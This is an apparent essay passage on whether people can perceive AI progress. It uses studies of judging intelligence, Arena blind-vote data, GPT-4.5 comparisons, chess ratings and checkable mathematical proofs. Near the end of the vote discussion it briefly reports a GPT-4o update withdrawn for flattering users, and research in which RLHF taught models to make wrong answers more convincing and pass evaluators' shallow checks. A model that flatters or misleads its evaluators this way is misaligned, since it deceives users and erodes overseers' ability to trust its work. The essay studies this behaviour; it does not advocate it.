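The same seems to hold for skills. *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy* (Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on mental arithmetic with 224 participants. The researchers told each participant whether someone had solved a particular problem within 30 seconds, and asked which other problems that person would solve. Averaged over participants, the predictions explained 74% of the variation in the true success rates. Among the 30% of participants who were weakest at arithmetic, they explained 72%. The researchers withheld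 the person's answer so that a participant's own ability to check it could not affect the result.

Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, describe this reasoning with a version of item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Let θ be a person's ability, β the difficulty of a question, and S whether the person got it right. Then

P(θ | β, S) ∝ P(S | β, θ) × P(θ).

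The last term is what the observer believed about the person's ability beforehand, and the term before it is the chance of that result at each level of ability. A right answer to an easy question barely changes the estimate, because almost anyone would have got it right, while a right answer to a very hard one can change it a lot. The researchers found that this formula described people's guesses about trivia better than simpler rules of thumb. People could also pick out the question that would be most informative about someone.

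The second premise is therefore too broad, because estimating someone's ability from marked answers takes much less ability than marking them. A user who can't follow a model's proof could still learn a good deal about the model's ability from hearing that the proof is correct and that many mathematicians had failed to find one.

This carries over to AI only partly. The participants were predicting what other people could do, and they had a lifetime's experience of what people find hard but much less of what models find hard. Dubourg and colleagues also expect the ability to weaken in completely unfamiliar subjects. Someone who had never heard of superheroes would have little idea which questions about them are difficult, and most people are in that position with research mathematics.

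### Impressions of leaders and strangers

People usually judge each other on general impressions rather than test results. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied how intelligence affects such impressions at work. About eight colleagues rated how well each of 379 middle managers led, and 171 of the managers also had scores from a 12-minute intelligence test. Ratings rose with the manager's intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

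Simonton had predicted something like this in 1985. One part of his theory is that people have trouble understanding someone more than about 16 IQ points above them, so a very intelligent leader loses part of the group. The study supports that explanation only indirectly, because the researchers inferred the raters' average intelligence from their kind of job instead of testing it. The raters were also scoring leadership, and someone may find a manager brilliant but still not want to work for them.

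The comparison with AI is even looser, because Simonton's theory assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, whereas a user can ask a chatbot for a simpler explanation as often as they like. A simpler explanation may help the user understand, but it may also remove the signs of a more able model, as with Goedecke's clever person who causes no confusion.

A simpler part of the same theory explains another way a plateau could arise. Suppose that everyone can accurately tell only whether someone is more intelligent than they are. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, 50% of the population would judge a person at 100 to be smarter than themselves, 84% would judge a person at 116 to be smarter, and 98% a person at 132. Another 16 points would add only about two percentage points. If a polling company asked the public whether each new model seemed smarter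 than they were, the share saying yes would flatten out even if the models improved steadily and everyone judged them correctly.

People don't judge each other's intelligence very accurately. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* cites a correlation of .29 between measured intelligence and ratings by acquaintances. If both follow a bell curve, such ratings would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For *Intelligence is an illusion*, 161 students at Oregon State University each rated six strangers after a five-minute conversation. According to its subtitle, first impressions of intelligence "are probably wrong".

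More intelligent people seem to be slightly better judges of intelligence. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a recent German experiment by Christoph Heine and colleagues, who showed 198 people, mostly students, 50 one-minute videos of people doing tasks such as reading out a weather report or explaining what "symmetry" means. The viewers rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with test results. According to RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, the correlation between a viewer's own intelligence and their accuracy was about .21, so intelligence accounted for only about 4% of the differences in accuracy between viewers. The ability to read emotions mattered about as much.

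This effect is much weaker than the one Kruger and Dunning found with grammar tests, perhaps because a one-minute video contains few mistakes to catch. The more accurate viewers relied on how clearly people spoke, what they said, and the vocabulary they used. These are good clues with people, because a rich vocabulary and a clear explanation are hard to fake for a minute. They are probably much less useful for judging language models, which have written fluently for several generations. A user who relies on them may well think all recent models are about equally smart.

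### Uneven ability

Most users would first object that models still make silly mistakes. If a model is so far ahead of people, it seems odd that an ordinary user can spot its errors. In the example this can't happen, because a model that answers a question of difficulty 6 also answers every easier question. Real models are less consistent. In METR's tests, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 had a few failures on very easy tasks but succeeded on tasks that take people many hours.

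Suppose there are two subjects, say programming and visual puzzles, with ten questions each. In programming, the five generations have the same abilities as before. In visual puzzles they improve half as fast, with abilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The observer recognises errors up to difficulty 5 in both.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True errors, both subjects | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
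| Noticed errors in programming | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noticed errors in visual puzzles | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Noticed errors in total | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The true number of errors falls by three with each generation, but the number the observer notices falls by three, then two, then one, then one. The observer therefore keeps seeing some progress up to the last generation, instead of the sudden plateau that Goedecke expects, and to that extent the objection succeeds. But the observer still sees a slowdown that isn't there, and after the third generation all the progress they see comes from visual puzzles.

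Now suppose the models' ability at visual puzzles stays at 3. In programming, the models go from failing eight questions to failing none, but the observer notices 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 errors in total. Progress seems to have stopped while the models still make elementary mistakes, and the observer could reasonably take this as proof that the models have not overtaken them. Visible failures are therefore compatible with large improvements elsewhere, though they are not evidence of them.

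The mistake is natural because the same inference usually works with people. If a colleague can't do simple fractions, nobody expects them to be good at calculus. But the inference has limits even with people. Dubourg and colleagues also analysed trivia answers from more than 42,000 people and found that knowledge is more nested within a theme than across themes. Someone who knows rare facts about astronomy may not know even common facts about superheroes. An observer who expects a model's abilities to be nested like a person's may trust it with an easy problem that it will fail because it solved a hard one, or dismiss its solution to a hard problem because it failed an easy one.

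Trick questions have a related problem. Goedecke recalls that models used to fail simple puzzles, such as saying where a ball is after someone puts it in a box and puts the box in their pocket. Testers now have to be more devious, and he thinks this makes the results less informative. One reason is that people keep looking until they find a question the model gets wrong. They will probably find one for any model if they look long enough, so finding one is weak evidence about the model's ability. The length of the search would be better evidence. If a tester took a minute to trip up one model and a week to trip up the next, the second is better at that kind of question, and the tester can tell this without being smarter than either model.

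The same unevenness can appear within one job. A programmer may be much worse than a model at recalling the details of an unfamiliar programming language, and will miss many of the model's mistakes about it. If the same programmer is much better than the model at guessing what a client wants, they will catch most of its errors on that task. Their overall impression of whether models are improving will then depend heavily on which task they were doing that week.

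### How much a felt plateau tells us

Consider an observer whom the models have overtaken in some subject, and who starts out thinking that a stall and steady progress are equally likely. Suppose that if progress has stalled, there is a 95% chance that they feel a plateau. (It isn't 100%, because people sometimes imagine improvements.) If progress is steady, the chance is 90%, because they can't recognise most of the errors that have disappeared. When they do feel a plateau, the probability of a stall becomes

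P(stall | feeling) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The feeling has raised their confidence in a stall from 50% to 51%. Someone who started at 80% would end at 81%. These inputs are invented, but any two similar probabilities give much the same result.

By contrast, a specialist who can still catch most of the models' errors would probably notice steady progress, so their chance of feeling a plateau despite it might be only 10%. With the other numbers unchanged, their feeling would raise the probability of a stall from 50% to 90%. For the same reason, a layman's sense that models have stopped improving at visual puzzles may be good evidence that they have, if the layman is still better at those puzzles than the models are.

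When models have overtaken a group of observers, asking more of them whether progress has stalled adds very little evidence, because they will all feel a plateau for the same reason. If twenty such observers all felt a plateau independently, the probability of a stall would rise from 50% to about 75%, but their feelings are not independent.

None of this shows that models are improving, and the calculation would give much the same result if the alternative to a stall were accelerating progress. In his chess example, Goedecke would have seen no progress since the early 1980s, when engines could already beat him. He knows they kept improving because chess has ratings, and modern engines are rated about twice as high as those were.

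## What people noticed in blind comparisons of models

Language models have ratings too, and the best-known come from votes. On Arena (2026), a website that began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. By late November 2026, its main text ranking drew on 9.2 million votes and covered 427 models. Blind comparisons hide a model's name, price and publicity, so the result depends on the answers and the voter's judgement.

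OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 provided the closest thing to a direct test of Goedecke's supposition. In notes quoted in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put its pretraining compute at ten times that of GPT-4. OpenAI had not trained the model to reason before answering, so much of any improvement should have come from the base model.

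OpenAI had also changed GPT‑4.5's post-training, so the comparison was not a pure test. The company's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes new techniques for improving the model's "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation", qualities that voters are likely to notice.

### GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o

OpenAI asked testers to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 by a small margin in all three kinds of request that DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* lists. The table converts each win rate into an Elo difference. The last column shows roughly how many blind comparisons someone would need for an 80% chance of getting a result that coin tosses would produce less than one time in twenty.

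| Kind of request | Preferred GPT-4.5 | Elo difference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 63.2% | 94 | about 110 |
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 | about 400 |
| Creative | 56.8% | 48 | about 420 |

Someone who tries a new model on a dozen everyday requests therefore has little chance of showing that it is better, even if they judge every answer as well as OpenAI's testers did.

For comparison, Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* quotes a comment by Nathan Labenz that the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 only 70/30, which is a lead of 147 points. GPT-4.5's 94-point lead over GPT-4o on professional requests was about two thirds of that, and its lead on everyday requests was about one third.

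But GPT-4o was not the original GPT-4. OpenAI had been improving its models for two years in between. If testers would have preferred GPT-4o to the original GPT-4 just 58% of the time, that would add 56 points, making the whole step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 about 150 points on professional requests, roughly the same as the step before it. This comparison is rough because Labenz's figure doesn't separate professional requests from the rest. Still, the two steps could have been equal without anyone voting on the original GPT-4 against GPT-4.5, which would have shown it.

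Win rates also shrink when both models are good enough. Mowshowitz wanted to see the comparison repeated with an "about the same" button, or without the questions that GPT-4o already answered about as well as possible. Suppose the difference between two models shows on a share d of requests, and that voters choose the better model on those with probability q. On the others they choose at random. Then

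observed win rate = d × q + (1 − d)/2.

If the difference showed on only half of the professional requests and testers split evenly on the rest, they must have preferred GPT-4.5 about 76% of the time when it did show to reach 63.2% overall. That would be a gap of about 204 Elo points, more than twice the measured one.

By the same formula, steady progress can look like a slowdown. For example, three successive releases might each win 75% of the votes against their predecessors on requests hard enough to separate the two models. If such requests make up 80% of the total at the first release, 40% at the second and 20% at the third, the observed win rates are 70%, 60% and 55%, or 147, 70 and 35 Elo points. This can happen even if the models are no smarter than the voters, because a growing share of requests are for things that the previous model could already do.

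GPT-4.5's gains in knowledge fit this pattern. On SimpleQA, a test of short but difficult factual questions, it answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Few everyday requests depend on an obscure fact, and a user who asks about one may not know whether the answer is right. GPT-4.5 also gained almost 18 percentage points on GPQA, a test of advanced science. Jaime Sevilla, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had come to expect a gain of about 10 points from a tenfold increase in training compute, and was puzzled that people "are just not impressed".

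### Karpathy's poll

Karpathy was not surprised that the improvement was hard to point to. He remembered a hackathon two years earlier at which people looked for prompts where GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. They found some, but "slam dunk" examples were rare. GPT-4.5 felt similar to him, in that everything was a little better but no single example showed it clearly.

He then ran a public test on Twitter, where he posted five prompts, each with one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model, and let people vote. According to Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, he planned to reveal after eight hours which model had written which answer. The older model won the vote on four of the five prompts. Willison identifies it as GPT-4o, while in other accounts it is GPT-4. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*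 reports that GPT-4.5 received 56%, 43% and 35% of the vote on the first three prompts.

GPT-4.5's answer got 35% of the vote, while about two thirds of voters preferred the other model's answer, a slightly larger majority than GPT-4.5 won on OpenAI's professional requests. The result should have been close to even if voters had been unable to tell the two answers apart, so they could detect a difference. If GPT-4.5's answer really was the better one, they ranked the two wrongly.

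Five prompts are too few to show which model people prefer in general, however many people vote. If each prompt were a coin toss, the older model would win at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Even if most voters would prefer GPT-4.5's answer on 57% of all possible prompts, the older model would still win at least four of five about 11% of the time. The poll is therefore compatible with OpenAI's figures. The voters were also whoever happened to see the posts. According to TBPN Digest (2025), the prompts were humorous, so the answers couldn't be marked right or wrong, and people differ about what is funny.

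Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5's answer every time. He joked that he had better taste than the voters, but also said that he might have imagined the differences or picked poor examples, or that the result might have been close and the sample too small. Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems "so stark and obvious", and Peter Wildeford pointed out that ranking models by their writing requires judges who recognise good writing. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI for a living and liked GPT-4.5, preferred the older model's answer on three of the five, though he thought both answers were bad in all three cases. He also asked Claude to guess which model wrote each answer and say which answers were better, and its replies looked more or less random.

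The appeal to taste applies Goedecke's second premise to writing, claiming that only a sufficiently good reader can see how good the writer is. This could well be true, but as Mowshowitz warns, it easily becomes circular, with good taste defined as whatever people with taste prefer. Pollsters could avoid this circularity by first testing the judges on pairs of texts whose relative quality is undisputed, then counting only the votes of those who did well. Karpathy's poll didn't do this, so poor taste among the voters and a small improvement in the model explain its result equally well.

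### Was the step small, or only hard to see?

Earlier models had not needed defending in this way. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people quickly collected examples of things that only the new model could do, such as puzzles that GPT-4 solved easily and GPT-3.5 could not. Many of these examples were obscure, which may be why Karpathy remembers them as hard to find, but people didn't need taste to see the difference once someone had found one. The pairs of answers that circulated after GPT-4.5's release were often similar, and bad in similar ways, which suggests to a sceptic that the improvement really was smaller.

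One reply is that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with the wrong model. GPT-4o may have used several times as much training compute as the original GPT-4, and other companies had released models of every strength in between. On this view, people missed the improvement because it came in small steps, and the difference between GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 of March 2023 should be obvious. A blind comparison of those two models would test this. There is already some evidence against it, since people who ignore minor releases should notice the whole jump at once, and at least some of them did not.

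Improvements in text prediction may also become harder to notice as models get better. A weak model makes mistakes of grammar and sense that anyone can see. Once those are gone, the remaining improvements are in things like word choice, the timing of a joke or a detail about a little-known subject, which readers need more knowledge and attention to notice. This explanation is probably partly true, but it isn't by itself evidence of progress.

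People also reacted to the price. GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input text and 15 times as much for output text. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought it "not that much better than 4o" for the money, and provisionally pushed back his expected dates for advanced AI. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also pushed his back slightly, mostly for other reasons. So a disappointing release can change serious forecasts, even though the blind votes left it quite unclear how much better GPT-4.5 was.

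### GPT-5

GPT-5 got an even worse reception in August 2025. That month, Willison quoted a newspaper column that described a "lingering sense of disappointment" and unimpressed comments on YouTube. The reaction is poor evidence about base models, because Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 may have come from timing. It scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but three quarters of that gain had already come with o3, four months earlier. People who used o3 had seen most of the improvement before GPT-5 came out.

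The same newspaper column suggested that the model might at least be good at programming, and programmers did come to like it. By November, Goedecke preferred GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-Codex was slower but solved more of his hard problems. He credits GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex with ending Anthropic's monopoly on models for long programming tasks.

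This supports his view that a model's quality becomes clear over months of real work rather than in a first conversation. But GPT-5-Codex was not the model people had judged at the launch, so some of the change of opinion may have been a correct response to a better product.

### What else wins votes

People may prefer an answer for its style even when the model that wrote it is no more capable. OpenAI illustrated GPT-4.5's emotional intelligence by publishing its reply to someone who had failed a test, next to an older-style reply. GPT-4.5's reply contains brief sympathy and a question about whether the person wants to talk or would prefer a distraction. The other is a numbered list of six pieces of advice. Most people would probably prefer the short reply, but a company could train a much weaker model to write it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an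 enormous leap* describes a similar case. Both models correctly named the winner of an Oscar, and the reviewer preferred GPT-4.5 partly because GPT-4o had answered a simple request for an opinion with an essay and a numbered list.

Instructions about style can matter more than the choice of model. In a version of the Turing test at the University of California, San Diego, nearly 300 participants each chatted with a person and a machine and had to say which was which. Dataconomy (2025) reports that they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when researchers had told it to play someone who knew pop culture well, and 36% without that instruction. If we treat each choice as a vote, the persona raised GPT-4.5's rating by about 270 Elo points, nearly three times its lead over GPT-4o on professional requests. The model's underlying ability was the same in both conditions, though participants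 were judging how human it seemed rather than how good its answers were.

Even the position of an answer on the screen affects votes. In 2026 Arena began to count comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in them. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for this by estimating the biases along with the models' abilities. Ignoring the second bias, the correction looks like this:

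ln(odds that the left model wins) = θleft − θright + γ.

Here θ is a model's ability on the logarithmic Bradley–Terry scale, and γ is the advantage of being on the left. Each model appears on both sides, so the votes are enough to separate its ability from the advantage of position.

One can correct for length or formatting in the same way, but the results are harder to interpret. The side of the screen has nothing to do with quality, but an answer may be longer because the model had more to say, so removing the whole effect of length may also remove some real improvement. The size of such effects also varies with the task. Arena found that style affected votes differently when models used web search, and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for that ranking while it studied why.

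Companies can also train for votes directly. Karpathy complained in 2025 that AI companies were overfitting to Arena by collecting its prompts and using its rankings in training. Around the same time, an updated GPT-4o overtook GPT-4.5 in most of Arena's categories, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Can the Updated GPT-4o Really Beat GPT-4.5?*. Since January it had risen from fifth to first in coding and from fourteenth to second in mathematics. A cheaper model had quickly erased the advantage that voters had seen in GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger pretraining run. These may have been real gains, but we can't determine from the votes alone how much of the rise came from greater ability and how much from a more appealing style.

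Another update that April showed how much users' approval of a model can differ from its quality. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too flattering. OpenAI said that users in a small trial had liked the new version, while some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported a more worrying effect, in which training made models' answers more convincing but not more often correct. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. The researchers applied it to small models that answered questions about long texts or wrote programs, and gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the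 reading questions and 18 on the programs. Some of the programs passed the evaluators' simple checks but failed on other inputs.

Those models are now old, and the evaluators were short of time, so the figures don't apply to current systems. But the mechanism still affects Goedecke's argument that observers miss real progress. He doesn't consider that training models to win observers' approval may also lead those observers to see progress that hasn't happened.

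### The leading models of 2026

By late 2026, voters on Arena had almost stopped distinguishing between leading models. The table shows selected models from the November 22 ranking. The last column gives each model's expected share of votes against Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

| Model | Arena score | Expected share against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 53.4% |
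| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 50.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 | 50.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 49.9% |

The top model would beat one from nine months earlier in about 53 of 100 votes. A single user would need about 1,650 blind comparisons to establish a difference that small. Anthropic's models score almost the same as each other, and Fable 5.2 is one point behind Opus 4.6.

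Test results are very different. Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 on Epoch AI's ECI, and Fable 5.2 scores far higher. In an earlier Arena ranking from 2026, Fable 5 scored 1,506 and Opus 4.6 scored 1,505, although Fable 5 was listed at twice the price. Customers who pay double presumably get something that these votes don't measure.

This is close to the plateau that Goedecke predicted, but his explanation is only one of several. Arena presents its ranking as showing which model is best at "everyday chat", and the models may be about equal at that. Companies may also have stopped tuning their models to please voters and put more effort into tasks that take hours, which nobody can judge from two short answers.

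Some of the difference between models returns on harder requests. In November 2025, Arena added a ranking based on the most expert-level 5.5% of its prompts, chosen for their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply than its earlier set of hard prompts, which includes about a third of the total. The formula for diluted votes predicts this result, but Goedecke would predict it too, since people who ask expert questions are more likely to be able to judge the answers. We therefore can't tell from this result which explanation matters more.

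Arena has since started to track what users do as well as how they vote. Its ranking of agents, which began in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. One of these signals, steerability, at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. The newest models needed correcting less often, but the score did not reflect this until Arena revised it in September. Fewer corrections are a more natural sign of progress than a vote between two paragraphs, because the user is trying to get something done. But users correct only the mistakes they notice, so a model whose errors had merely become harder to spot would also score better.

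## Results that can be judged without understanding how they were reached

We can judge some of a model's results without noticing its mistakes, and chess is the clearest case. Suppose the weak player in Goedecke's comparison, who thinks engines have stalled, has an Elo rating of 1,200 and plays three generations of engine rated 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800. By the Elo formula, each 400-point increase in the engine's rating divides the player's odds by ten.

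| Engine's rating | Player's expected score | Chance that the player loses 100 games in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 point in 101 games | 37% |
| 2,400 | 1 point in 1,001 games | 90% |
| 2,800 | 1 point in 10,001 games | 99% |

The last column ignores draws. A run of 100 losses is only about 1.1 times as likely against the strongest engine as against the middle one, so the player learns almost nothing from it about which of the two is better. The player would need about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of beating the middle engine even once.

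Now suppose the player has the engines play each other. With a 400-point lead, the stronger engine should score about 91%. It has about a 90% chance of winning at least ten games out of twelve, while an engine no better than its opponent would do so about 2% of the time. A few dozen games would show beyond reasonable doubt which engine is stronger.

The player can also test Goedecke's supposition. If the third engine beats the second as often as the second beats the first, the two steps are equal in Elo points. The test takes more than 100 games, because a score of 91 out of 100 is compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 300 to 580 points. After 1,000 games at the same rate, which the engines can play unattended, the range narrows to about 365 to 440.

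The weak player can tell the engines apart, rank them and measure the gaps between them, knowing only the rules and the results. They don't need to understand the moves, because an opponent of similar strength exposes the mistakes they would have missed. Anyone with two engines can therefore make the objective measure of chess ability that Goedecke assumes is unavailable. The plateau comes from how the player chose to judge the engines. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how many of a model's outputs come with something like the result of a game.

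### Judging the moves

Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) estimates players' strength from their moves alone, which makes it possible to compare players who never met. They ran a strong engine over positions from human tournament games and compared the move each player chose with the engine's valuation of the alternatives. They then fitted one number for how small a difference in value a player responds to, and another for how consistently the player avoids bad mistakes. They used games by players with known Elo ratings to convert these numbers into ratings. This let them compare players from different decades, and they found that ratings had stayed quite constant over time.

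The method needs a judge much stronger than the players. If a player looks further ahead than the judging engine, the engine will count some of the player's best moves as errors, just as Dunning's students marked right answers wrong because they differed from their own. An engine can therefore be used to rate grandmasters or older engines, but the strongest engine can't be rated this way until a stronger one exists.

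Game results are less useful for comparing near-perfect engines, because such engines mostly draw. Suppose the better of two engines wins 2% of their games, loses 0.5% and draws the rest. It wins four out of every five games that have a winner, but its overall score is 50.75%, a lead of about 5 Elo points. Someone would need almost 900 games for an 80% chance of establishing that it is better. Organisers of engine tournaments get more wins and losses by starting games from positions where one side already has an advantage, but this also tests the engines on positions they might never have reached by themselves.

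### Finding and checking

Most work has no opponent, but some of it has a result that is much easier to check than to produce. Take a 4 × 4 grid in which every entry is a plus or a minus, and any two rows must agree in exactly two places. One solution is

+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

We can check the grid by comparing six pairs of rows, but we might have to go through many of the 65,536 possible grids to find it by trial and error.

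In the general version of this puzzle, any two rows must agree in exactly half their places. Such a grid is called a Hadamard matrix. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes the 668 × 668 case in a list of problems for AI systems that had no known solution when Epoch AI chose them. The number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits, but a program can check a proposed grid in about a second by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. The program is short, and a schoolchild could use it to confirm a model's correct answer. A persuasive explanation can make a wrong essay look right, but a grid with even one wrong entry would still fail the check.

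A task is checkable if a person or machine can verify the result without being able to produce it. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the chance that they do at 96%. Observers of AI don't need that proof, because a solution that nobody has found in decades of trying is hard enough to find in practice.

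### Convincing someone who could never work it out

A finished grid is all anyone needs to check that it is correct. Other claims don't have such short proofs. The ordinary way for an engine to prove that White can force a win from some chess position is to give an answer to every possible defence. Nobody could read the whole list, but a checker can do better by asking the engine questions.

Suppose a colour-blind person is holding two balls that a friend says are red and green. The person puts the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would answer correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. After twenty right answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the colours differ, even though they can't see the difference.

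The same test would have been useful after Karpathy's poll. Someone could have shown him new pairs of answers and asked him which one in each pair came from GPT-4.5. If he had got twenty out of twenty right, even readers who couldn't judge the prose themselves would have known that he was perceiving a real difference, though not that it was an improvement.

Theorists call such an exchange an interactive proof. The checker, or verifier, has limited time and some random numbers, and questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems that such proofs can handle, equals PSPACE, the class that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes the problem of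 determining who wins many board games, on boards of any size, as long as the games can't go on too long.

The trick is to turn the claim into a sum and then test it at random points. Let

g(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy,

and suppose that a dishonest prover says that g adds up to 12 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 10.

1. The verifier asks for the formula that remains after adding over y only. The honest answer is 4x + 3, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 10. To support the claim of 12, the prover has to send something else, such as 4x + 4.
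2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula will almost certainly be wrong there. In this case it gives 24 when the true value is 23.
3. The verifier fixes x at 5 and asks for the formula in y. The honest answer is 13y + 5, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 23, so the prover has to lie again, perhaps with 12y + 6.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and works out g(5, 7) directly. The true value is 96. The prover's formula gives 90, and the lie comes out.

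With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four cases in less time. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 cases, but the questioning takes 100 rounds. If the verifier picks each value from a billion possibilities, the chance that the verifier will accept a false total for a sum of this kind is at most one in ten million.

Goedecke's second premise is therefore not always true of limited observers. In principle, a weak player could query an engine about a suitable board game and become practically certain that it had a forced win, without understanding the strategy. But the claim being checked has to be exact enough to turn into arithmetic, and nobody knows how to do that for "this is good advice".

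### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical proofs are the most important kind of checkable output at the moment and the strongest evidence against a general plateau. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved by AI or with its help within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. A few years earlier, people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched the world's best school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

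A reader can see progress in that sequence without following any of the proofs. At the old record pace, about two of the hundred problems would have been resolved in six months. Open problems also avoid one of Goedecke's main objections to test scores, since a company can't train a model on an answer that nobody has found. An outsider doesn't have to trust a test-writer about how hard the questions are either, because able people had tried to solve many of these problems for decades and failed.

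The figures in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) count against the idea that the models are no better and companies have simply spent more on running them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and, by the paper's very rough estimate, cost between $100 and $1,000. That rules out huge teams of agents working on each problem. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most did not come from searching for a single exception to a conjecture.

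Experts could also see the jump. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the days after the release. One of them, Tim Santens, had considered a major result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative". Few people could judge how the model had reached its results, as Sauer did, but anyone could count them.

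### What a proof checker leaves to people

The proof that VP ≠ VNP shows how a result can be established before anyone has understood it. The problem concerns two quantities that can be computed from a square grid of numbers. If the rows of a 2 × 2 grid are a, b and c, d, then

determinant = ad − bc, and permanent = ad + bc.

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of products that take one number from each row and each column. A 20 × 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

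On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal version of Claude, and OpenAI released another within four hours. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's bound. For some positive constant c, the number of steps for an n × n grid must eventually be at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3)).

Any polynomial shortcut would take at most about n^k steps, or 2^(k log n), for some fixed k. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every fixed multiple of log n, no polynomial shortcut is possible.

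*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. No mathematician had gone through the proof when Anthropic posted it, but Aaronson accepted it the next day because the Lean version certifies the result to a higher standard than journals normally require.

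Lean's checker is a program that compares each step of a proof with fixed rules of logic. It can do this without an explanation of why the proof works, just as a chess program can confirm a checkmate without an explanation of the moves that led to it. But the check only establishes that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that people must still check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper, with no missing condition or altered definition.

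This could go wrong if a definition is mistaken. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined a prime as 2 or any odd number above 1, the conjecture would become trivial, because 4 is 2 + 2 and every larger even number is 3 plus an odd number above 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would not be a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

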